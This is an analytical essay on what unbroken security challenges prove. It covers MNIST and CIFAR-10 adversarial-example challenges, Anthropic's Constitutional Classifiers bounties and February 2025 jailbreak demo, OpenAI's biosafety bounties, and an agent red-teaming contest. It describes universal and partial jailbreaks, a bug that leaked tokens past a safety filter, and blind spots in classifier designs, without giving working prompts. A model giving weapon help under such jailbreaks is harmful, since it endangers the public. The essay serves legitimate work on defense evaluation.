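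Faster methods of proof give up exactness and guarantee only that no change below a certain size will fool the classifier. They tend to leave a wide gap between that size and the smallest change an attack can find. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the guaranteed size on MNIST was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change PGD could find. For one image, a proof might cover changes up to 0.05 while the best attack needs 0.15, leaving it unknown whether a change between those sizes could succeed. Most of that gap probably comes from weak proofs rather than weak attacks. On small networks for which Tjeng and colleagues knew the exact answer, the best guarantee covered less than half the true distance, whereas the attack that Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested usually came much closer.

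### Three misleading plateaus

Overall, the MNIST scores fall quickly and then level off just above 88%. Attackers may well have nearly reached the true robust accuracy, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because scores in the same two challenges had levelled off before and then dropped again.

The CIFAR-10 score of 63.39%, set by attackers who lacked the weights, stood for five months and was at least 16 points too high. On MNIST, the white-box score of 89.62% stood for more than six months after the leaderboard opened, until the first outside entry lowered it by 77 images. Perhaps hardly anyone had tried before then. Gowal and colleagues found a third plateau in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, where ordinary PGD stopped improving however many starting points they added. Its best score against the challenge network was 44.51%. MultiTargeted reached a lower score with the same amount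 of computation, so the network still had errors that PGD could not find.

The later MNIST scores have better support than any of these. Attackers had the weights, submitted entries for more than three years, and used quite different methods. The Square Attack, which took first place in January 2020, uses only the network's output scores and no gradients, so it should not get stuck in the same places as PGD. It reduced accuracy to 88.25%, within 25 images of the best posted result. If gradient-based attacks had missed a large group of errors, a method like this would have had a good chance of finding some of them.

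Agreement between attacks can still be misleading. Gowal and colleagues combined three attacks on the MNIST classifier and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. The combined score was 88.18%, only three images below that of the best single attack, which suggested that almost no other images could be broken. By 2021 a new attack had broken at least 18 more. The three earlier attacks tended to miss the same images because all were versions of PGD, though in this case they missed only a small number.

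The end of the curve deserves less weight than the middle. Only two entries arrived after February 2020, and together they gained six images. That could mean few errors remained or that researchers had moved on to other problems. The last gains are also too small to matter for most purposes. At this accuracy, the choice of test images adds an uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points either way to any estimate of how the classifier would do on new handwriting.

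The digit classifier's true robust accuracy on the test set is probably not far below 88%. An accuracy of 86% or 87% would not be surprising, but 70% would mean that every attacker since 2018 had missed at least 1,800 images. This estimate applies only to attacks within the bound of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) examined attacks outside that bound while the challenge was still new. The classifier has held up better than most image defenses of the period, many of which other researchers broke soon after publication.

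A stable score can still be low. The evidence that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps about 44% accuracy under attack is nearly as good, but an attacker can still fool it on more than half of all images. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, lists a model from October 2020 that keeps 65.87% accuracy under the same kind of attack.

The organizers of both challenges left out how many attacks failed. They received every entry by email and scored it themselves, so they could also have published the unsuccessful entries, with the method and amount of computing used for each. Readers could then have seen whether a score had stopped falling because attackers kept failing or because they had stopped trying.

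## A language model safeguard that survived one challenge and fell in the next

The two image classifiers did not change while researchers attacked them, but Anthropic has rebuilt Constitutional Classifiers, its safeguard against universal jailbreaks, several times since 2024 and has paid outsiders to attack successive versions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first challenge, which lasted two months, but the next, a public demo in February 2025, produced one within a week.

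### How the filters work

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. In the original design, an input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears. After each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker has to get past both classifiers and Claude's training to refuse.

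The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic had a language model write example conversations of both kinds, then varied them by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks. It trained the classifiers on the results.

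To measure what each part contributes, Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of prompts from the first challenge. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### The 2024 bounty

Anthropic received 800 applications for its first challenge and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken language models before. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

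A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a Claude model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. For most of the program, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine had answers to more than six. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant had answered more than six questions, even across all their reports.

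One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report because the classifiers themselves had worked. But an attacker would benefit regardless of which part of the system failed, and Anthropic later accepted in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that jailbreaks caused by such failures are legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, it is debatable whether the safeguard survived its first challenge.

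The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the program into short intervals, counted those in which each participant sent a query, and chose the interval length whose totals best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They note that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all these figures too high.

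### The February 2025 demo

The prototype in the bounty was too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then updated the system, and the new classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a demo. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons.

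Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. One, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal because it fed Claude parts of the last answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. HackerOne, which helped run the demo, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two each used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

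Almost everything had changed since the bounty:

| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| System | Prototype that refused too much | Updated version |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
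| Feedback | One retry after grading | Automatic grader, with repeated tries |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | None at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The participant counts for the two challenges measure different things. The demo's count of 339 includes only people who passed the first level, so it leaves out an unknown number who tried and failed.

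The automatic grader may have mattered most. Anthropic found that everyone who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Bounty participants could see whether the classifiers had blocked an answer, but they could revise a submission only once after learning whether the answers were detailed enough. A real attacker would have even less help and might have to test an answer by following its instructions.

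The grader's pass marks were not especially lenient, ranging from 42% to 91% of the unguarded model's average score. For seven of the eight questions, they were above the 50% used in the bounty. The grader made mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 10% of submissions for the fourth question. However, Anthropic calculated that corrections would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions, and most people who encountered an error ran the grader again.

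It is harder to tell how much the other changes mattered. The filter refused less, which probably helped attackers. The narrower set of questions probably helped them too, because a disguise that works for chemistry may not work for nuclear physics. The demo also let in skilled people whom Anthropic had not selected for the bounty. The prizes are a less likely explanation, because the bounty paid for partial success and the demo initially offered money only to the first people to finish.

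### One break rate for both challenges

These changes may not be needed to explain the different results. Suppose that both systems were equally hard to break and that every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The demo's one success in about 3,700 hours suggests a rate of 1/3,700 per hour. The chance that *T* hours pass without a success is then

(1 − 1/3,700)ᵀ ≈ e^(−*T*/3,700)

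If the bounty took 3,000 hours, a campaign of the same length would have a 44% chance of ending unbroken, even against a system as weak as the one in the demo. The chance is 28% with the average estimate of 4,720 hours and 13% with the upper estimate of 7,417 hours. None of these probabilities is low enough to show that the prototype was stronger than the demo system.

A 3,000-hour campaign has a power of 0.56 against a system with this break rate. If the system survives, the odds that nobody can break it rise by a factor of 2.25. A system that had a 90% chance of being breakable before the campaign would still have an 80% chance of being breakable afterwards.

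The estimated rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. A system would survive a 3,000-hour campaign 1% of the time at the first rate and 98% of the time at the second. The demo and bounty results are therefore consistent with the two systems being equally strong or very different in strength.

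The 3,700-hour figure may also be too low. The Decoder (2025) reports that Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave it on February 9, when one person had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's final results repeat the figure, so it may leave out the last part of the demo. If the true total was 4,200 hours, the chance of surviving 3,000 hours rises only slightly, from 44% to 49%.

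The choice of what to count matters more. Four entrants in the demo got the model to answer every question by some means, or one for every 925 hours. At that rate, there would be only a 4% chance of nobody doing so in 3,000 hours. In the bounty, nobody came close to getting fully detailed answers to every question, although more participants may have come close by the lower standard Anthropic used for payments. The changes between the challenges may therefore have made it easier to get all the questions answered, even if one universal jailbreak is too few to show it.

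### Working hours, calendar days and new ideas

Assuming a constant break rate ignores what attackers learn as they go, and the demo's results make that assumption doubtful. If each of the four successes had been equally likely to occur at any time during the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Counting from the third day, when Anthropic announced the prizes, raises the chance to about 2.6%.

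Passing eight levels takes a long time, which explains the delay. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours of work, and 50 hours on average. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. Someone who started on February 3 and worked seven hours a day would reach 33 hours on the fifth day. The system's survival until then was therefore weak evidence of strength. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have reported that the system withstood roughly 2,600 hours of attacks (assuming people worked at a steady pace) without anyone passing every level.

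The total hours also don't show how the work was divided among participants. The four successful entrants together spent about 200 hours, or 5% of the total. Participants averaged about 11 hours in the demo and 26 in the bounty (the average estimate of 4,720 hours divided by 183 active people). Some people must have worked far longer than average, but a sponsor who wants to know whether a challenge was long enough should report how many participants spent at least 33 hours.

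Calendar time also matters because people need time to hear about a challenge, fit it around their jobs and return to an idea after a few days. The bounty lasted about eight times as many days as the demo, which gave each participant more time to think, but the demo drew about ten times as much work per day. Readers told only that a safeguard survived for two months can't tell how many hours people spent attacking it.

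Some attacks depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and adding participants or time to a challenge does not guarantee that someone will have it. In May 2025, Anthropic pointed out that most language models did not yet have this kind of classifier, so attackers would probably adapt as the technique spread. Anthropic's later testing exposed a general weakness in the original design. The output classifier could not see the question, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself but was dangerous to someone who knew the question. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes the first automated attack to produce a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months of research, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard for its bounty. A two-month challenge would probably have ended before the researchers were ready.

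New ideas also make past hours of attack a poor guide to future ones, because the break rate may stay close to zero for a long time and then jump once somebody publishes a method. The MNIST scores instead declined slowly, with each new attack exposing only a few more images.

### The 2026 successor

After the demo, Anthropic ran invitation-only bounty programs. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That program ended on May 18, 2025, and its participants moved to a second one, which tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

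*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results of later bounties and compares four systems. The "last-generation" system has separate input and output classifiers and guarded the same model as in the May bounty. Anthropic replaced it with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the question, then added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens conversations first by reading the model's internal calculations. In a month-long trial alongside the live service, this version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

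All four bounties had eight questions, and a high-risk vulnerability again means an attack that succeeds on more than five:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

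Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The attack that exploited it must have obtained answers to six or seven of the eight questions, since no attack obtained answers to all eight. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reported this vulnerability and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

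At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a campaign of 1,736 hours would find none about 63% of the time. Counting attempts instead of hours gives a similar result. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak in about 300,000 chats, 198,000 attempts would produce none 52% of the time. The final version's clean record was therefore more likely than not even if it was no stronger than the system that was broken in February 2025.

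A comparison within the later bounties is fairer because their methods were more alike, but it leads to a similar conclusion. At the last-generation system's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce none about 32% of the time. The high-risk vulnerabilities are slightly better evidence. At the last-generation system's rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is 12%. At the two-stage classifier's rate, the expected number is 1.7, and the chance of one or none is 48%. So Anthropic has some evidence that the final version is stronger than the last-generation system, but hardly any that it is stronger than the two-stage one.

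*Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes the 30 hours needed to find the vulnerability in the final version as the longest minimum discovery time of any system. This is a poor comparison because the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally strong. The paper acknowledges that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing. Attackers needed 33 hours on average to find the high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system, so the one in the final version was not unusually hard to find.

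For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably helped them. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The new rewards gave participants a reason to look for universal jailbreaks but less reason to report partial ones, so they could have lowered the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported even if the defense had stayed the same.

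### Evidence from one version about another

The two-stage system is the clearest example of how little an unbroken bounty can reveal. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as against the final version, and no single jailbreak got the system to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Yet *Constitutional Classifiers++* discloses in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Without that footnote, readers could not have known that the system was breakable. The final version may be stronger, but 198,000 attempts in the same kind of bounty cannot rule out similar attacks.

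A developer can sometimes infer that one version of a defense is robust from a result on another. If two versions use the same classifiers and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one blocks everything the lenient one blocks and more. Any attack that gets past the strict version will also get past the lenient one, so if the lenient version is unbreakable, the strict one is too, but the reverse does not follow. Developers usually test a strict prototype and then make it more lenient for customers, so they cannot transfer the result this way. Anthropic changed more than a threshold between the bounty and the demo, so this reasoning does not apply exactly, but it is a reason to expect that the successor was weaker than the prototype's survival suggested.

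When Anthropic released its classifiers for general use in May 2025, it warned in its safeguards report that they might be less robust than those in the demo because they were smaller and had a lower target for mistaken refusals. To compare versions, Anthropic reran successful attacks from its earlier bounty. The system that had survived the bounty blocked 93.1% of them, and the planned release blocked 98.3%.

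Rerunning old attacks is a good way to check that an update has not reintroduced a known vulnerability. It also removes differences in the participants, prizes and length of the challenge, since every version faces the same attacks. However, the old attacks were designed for an older system. Participants in later bounties found four universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system, which had the same basic design as the one that survived in 2024. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026, but their attacks did not adapt to the model.

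A break is easier to test on another version of a system than a survival is, because a developer can rerun the known attack. Running the demo's universal jailbreak on the 2024 prototype, with the original ten questions, would show whether that attack depended on the changes between the two systems. The prototype was breakable all along if the jailbreak worked on it. If the jailbreak failed, someone would still need to attack the prototype with the demo's grader to learn whether another attack could succeed.

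## What the rules of a challenge leave out

Even if skilled people attack a defense for months and report everything they find, they test it only against the attacks that the rules reward. The people who rely on the defense face any attack that somebody has the means and motive to make. The challenge therefore leaves untested the attacks that could harm users but could not win.

Surviving a challenge gives users little assurance if a harmful attack outside the rules is likely to exist. Suppose that an attack within the rules is 90% likely to exist, and that a harmful attack outside them is also 90% likely to exist, independently of the first. The chance of at least one is then 99%. If the challenge had a 95% chance of finding an attack within the rules when one exists, surviving it lowers the first probability to 31% but leaves the second at 90%, so the chance of at least one is still 93%.

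### Digits outside the pixel bound

The MNIST challenge let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3, and its network kept about 88% accuracy under every attack within that bound. The bound stands in for the vaguer condition that a person would still read the same digit. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that although pictures with close pixel values usually look alike, pictures can also look alike when their pixel values are far apart. Moving a digit slightly to the left, for example, changes many pixels completely but leaves the digit just as easy to read.

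Engstrom and colleagues rotated digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction, trying 775 combinations for each image. A network similar to the one in the challenge, with the same kind of adversarial training, fell from 98.65% accuracy to 1.20%, while an ordinary network with no defense fell only to 26.02%. Ten random combinations per image were enough to cut the defended network's accuracy to 51%. Three of the researchers behind the MNIST challenge, including Mądry, co-wrote this paper, so they were open about the limits of their own rules. The weakness was also easy to reduce once found, as an ordinary network trained on randomly rotated and shifted digits kept 95.79% accuracy.

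In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen attacked the challenge network with altered digits designed to fool three undefended networks. Their attack keeps the total change across all 784 pixels small but doesn't limit the change to any one pixel. At one setting, it fooled the network on 94.5% of images with an average total change of 34. The challenge lets each pixel change by up to 0.3, which allows a total of up to 235 (784 × 0.3), but this rule would have disqualified their images because some pixels went almost all the way from black to white. Sharma and Chen called the rule "an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They judged by eye that their images looked less distorted than the alternatives, but they didn't run a study of human readers, so that part of their case is weaker.

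They also found a practical reason for the bound of 0.3. When they repeated the network's training with a bound of 0.4, the resulting network labeled only 11.35% of digits correctly, about what it would score by labeling every digit a one. The challenge therefore tested the defense at roughly the largest bound its training method could handle.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested the released network under three limits. One limit was on the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1.

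| Limit on the attacker | Accuracy of the challenge network | Accuracy of an undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most 0.3 | 88% | 0% |
| L2 distance of at most 1.5 | 35% | 8% |
| At most 12 pixels change, by any amount | 0% | 19% |

The defense made the network easier to fool when the limit was on the number of pixels an attacker could change. Changing four pixels was typically enough, compared with nine for the undefended network. An attacker who followed the official rules could add faint noise to the whole picture but could not turn four black pixels white.

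Rotations and shifts are a problem for newer networks too. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of their test images.

### Why protection against one attack need not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network trained the same way as the challenge network and found that its first layer had learned to block brightness below the bound and pass on only the excess. Most of an MNIST image is black, and raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 does not change this layer's output, but an attacker allowed to raise it to 1 can change the output easily.

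The same filter misleads testers who use gradient-based attacks. A small change to a black pixel does not affect the output if it stays below the threshold, so the gradient does not show that a larger change would work. In Schott and colleagues' tests under the L2 limit, the challenge network kept 88% accuracy against a gradient-based attack but 37% against an attack that used only the network's final labels. A tester who widened the rules but kept the gradient-based attack would have concluded that the network was robust to both kinds of change.

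A defense may also have to choose which attacks to resist. Tramèr and Boneh show this with a simple problem in which a classifier must decide whether a hidden value is +1 or −1. The classifier has one strong clue, which usually equals the hidden value, and many weak clues. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 times the hidden value with a standard deviation of 1. When the hidden value is +1, the weak clues add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time.

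An attacker who may change every clue by 0.06 can move the average sum from 300 to −300 but barely changes the strong clue. An attacker who may instead divide a total change of 2 among the clues in any way can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem can average better than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

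They caution that real images are more complicated and that such examples need not show that the conflict is unavoidable. The conflict also appeared in their experiments, but it was milder. The best MNIST network they trained against both pixel changes and rotations or shifts kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker could use whichever worked on each image. Networks trained against only one kind of attack kept 91.4% and 94.6% accuracy against that kind. When the attacker combined a smaller pixel change with a smaller rotation and shift, accuracy fell to 62.6%. Organizers who add a second kind of attack to the rules can therefore still fail to test a mixture of the two.

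### When the label should change

The MNIST rules have another gap, this one within the bound. They count any change in the classifier's label as an error, on the assumption that no permitted change turns one digit into another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white does well in a challenge, because small pixel changes seldom affect it. But someone can add grey strokes that turn a one into a four for any human reader, and the classifier will round the strokes away and still label the image "one".

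Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often a change within the bound can alter which digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to match it as closely as the bound allowed. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a success when at least 70% agreed on a new digit. With a bound of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 21 of the 100 digits. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method still gave the original label for all 21. An undefended network agreed with the human readers on a third of them.

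If the changes permitted in the MNIST challenge can turn 21% of digits into other digits, a classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on those images and score at most 79%. The challenge network scored 88%. The 21% estimate is based on only 100 digits, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%, but even 86% is below the network's score. Some of the network's success therefore probably comes from giving answers that people would call wrong.

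A mathematical proof does not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense whose designers had proved that it keeps at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 altered digits within that bound, the classifier kept its original answer 96% of the time but agreed with human readers only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The classifier misread digits that people could read even though the proof was correct and established that no attack existed within the rules, which is the strongest claim a challenge could support.

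A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that building one that always matches human judgment is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The alternative is to let people judge each picture.

### A contest without a distance limit

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explains that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. The bird-or-bicycle contest therefore let entrants take new photographs, use 3D rendering software or combine parts of several images, as long as human labelers agreed unanimously on what the result showed.

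Before opening the contest, the organizers held a warm-up with fixed attacks, including small pixel changes, rotations and shifts. In a version of the warm-up that used handwritten digits, a baseline network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method got every clean image right but every rotated or shifted one wrong. The entry that scored 100% against all the bird-or-bicycle attacks in December 2019 was a clear improvement. But Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defenses would fit the fixed attacks and fail against others, so they planned to follow the warm-up with an open contest.

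That contest never got past preparation, and the project's code was last updated in September 2020. No defense has faced the 90-day test, so nobody knows whether the winning entry would have survived attackers who could submit any picture.

The wide rules also took a lot of work to apply, because several people had to look at every attack, and the organizers planned to limit each team to ten a day. Even under these rules, the organizers discarded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, to make the defenders' task easier, though a camera in ordinary use would have to handle them.

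### OpenAI's biology bounties

A language model challenge has no pixel bound, but its winning condition can be just as narrow. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), entrants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 used almost the same wording, with five biosafety questions. Each condition disqualifies something that could be useful to a real attacker:

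| Condition | What it disqualifies |
|---|---|
| One prompt for all the questions | Using a different prompt for each question |
| A clean chat | An attack that depends on a long earlier conversation |
| An answer to every question | A method that fails on one question |
| No moderation triggered | An attack that sets off an alert after the answer has arrived |
| Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop (2026) | An attack that works only in another product |

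OpenAI had sensible reasons for rules like these. Its staff can quickly check a single prompt in a fresh chat, and a criminal could copy one just as quickly. But someone who wants dangerous information does not care whether it takes one prompt or six, and may accept losing an account to get it.

The number of questions strongly affects how hard a prize is to win. If a method has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it will answer all ten of the 2025 questions 11% of the time and all five of the 2026 questions 33% of the time. The 2026 prize was therefore easier to win, so if it went unclaimed after the same amount of effort, that would be better evidence that the defense is robust. But the 2026 rules were also narrower. The 2025 bounty offered another $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts, while in 2026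 OpenAI listed no such prize, only possible smaller awards for partial wins.

OpenAI also chose who could take part. Applicants in 2025 had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. Selection probably raised the average skill of participants, but it kept out people who wanted to stay anonymous or had no track record, and some real attackers fit that description.

Everyone who took part in OpenAI's bounties had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. None of OpenAI's three announcements reports a result. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 without saying whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. A company might raise the reward because nobody had won and it wanted stronger attempts, or because somebody had won and it wanted to test the fix. Outsiders can't tell which,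 so they have no basis for citing these bounties as examples of defenses that survived.

The agreement affects the public's evidence much more than OpenAI's. If the bounty has a power of 0.8 for OpenAI, but the company would announce only a quarter of breaks, the power for everyone else is 0.2. The public would then learn almost nothing from the lack of an announcement.

A company can easily justify keeping the method secret when the subject is biological weapons, but withholding the outcome is harder to justify. The company can publish the number of participants, attempts and successful attacks without helping anyone repeat the attacks. Anthropic published these numbers for the later bounties on its classifiers.

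### Universal and partial jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced in February 2025 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in its first bounty, Willison was disappointed that it had made a universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues argue for the stricter goal by considering a novice who needs help at almost every stage. Other people can reuse a universal method without understanding it, but without such a method, the novice needs a new trick for each stage. If ten stages each took 30 hours to jailbreak, the total would be 300 hours, and many people would give up.

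This argument works for novices. It is weaker for a trained person who needs help with only one of the ten stages, because a partial jailbreak may supply that stage. People can also combine partial jailbreaks. Two of the four people who passed every level of Anthropic's public demo each used several jailbreaks, so they got all the answers without a universal one.

The questions in a bounty are also only a sample of what a criminal might ask. A jailbreak that works on nine of ten test questions will probably work on most other similar questions. Anthropic later began treating success on more than five of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability, which partly addresses Willison's objection. A universal jailbreak is probably still the most dangerous single finding, so it makes sense to pay the most for one, but organizers can also publish how many questions every other attack worked on.

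### Telegram's eavesdropper

Telegram's 2013 encryption contest shows how much can depend on what the rules let an attacker do. Entrants had only intercepted messages to work with. Critics objected that this excluded realistic attacks, such as altering messages in transit or taking control of the server that passes them between users.

Suppose a messaging service has a flaw that lets its own server learn every user's key. Someone who only records the encrypted traffic may be unable to read any of it, so the service could go unbroken in an eavesdropping contest for years, even though a government that seized the server could read everything on the first day. More participants or a bigger prize would not expose the flaw, because no entrant has access to the server.

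Telegram's second contest partly addressed the objection by letting entrants act as the server. Nobody won it, which is evidence about a more realistic attacker. The first contest could not have provided that evidence, however long it ran.

### Which real attack would the rules have disqualified?

Readers can check a challenge for this kind of gap without knowing how to break the defense. They can take an attack that worked on a similar system, or one they have reason to fear, and ask whether it would have won under the rules. Gilbert and Chasse's attack on FEAL-8 would not have won, nor would a tilted digit in the MNIST challenge or a separate prompt for each of the five questions in OpenAI's 2026 bounty.

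A disqualified attack is not always a problem. The sponsor may test for it elsewhere, as OpenAI does with separate bounties for other safety and security flaws, or the attack may be impossible where the defense is used. If a machine straightens and centers every digit before reading it, tilted digits matter much less, so its owner can give the MNIST result more weight than the owner of a hand-held scanner can. If neither is true, the owner needs a different test, because a longer run of the same challenge would still exclude that attack.

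Sponsors could make this check easier by recording the entries they reject. If the MNIST organizers had tested the network on images that exceeded the bound and published the results, readers would have learned which attacks worked outside the rules, in addition to the failures within them.

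## Why these image models held while language model safeguards fell

The MNIST classifier still labeled 88% of digits correctly after four years of attacks, whereas attackers found a universal jailbreak in the public demo of Constitutional Classifiers within a week. But most image defenses have failed, and the two classifiers from Mądry and colleagues survived only by a lenient standard, so the contrast doesn't show that image models are easier to defend.

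### Most image defenses fell too

Researchers have spent years breaking published image defenses with adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three rounds of this work. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made it harder to calculate which pixels to change but did not make the classifier robust. The researchers got around all seven. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry broke thirteen more. The last round is the most worrying because the designers of those thirteen defenses had already tried adaptive attacks on them and had still overestimated them.

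Attacks in the three rounds broke 30 of 32 image defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later tested twelve language model defenses and broke them all. If language model defenses survived such attacks at the same rate as image defenses, one in 16, all twelve would still fail about 46% of the time. Neither group is a random sample, since researchers may choose defenses they expect to break or that illustrate a point. Still, these results give little reason to think that a typical image defense is stronger than a typical language model defense.

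The two classifiers in the challenges used adversarial training, one of the few methods that have withstood adaptive attacks. Comparing them with ordinary language model safeguards is unfair because it compares the few image defenses that have held up with language model defenses in general. Adversarial training also has serious drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to larger models, does not protect against other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

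Even the image models that held often misclassified images. Under the best attacks, the digit classifier mislabeled 1,200 of its 10,000 test images, and the photograph classifier mislabeled about 5,600.

### The language model record

Gray Swan held its Agent Red Teaming challenge from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on AI agents running on 22 models. The agents had rules to follow in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and attackers tried to make it buy a gun.

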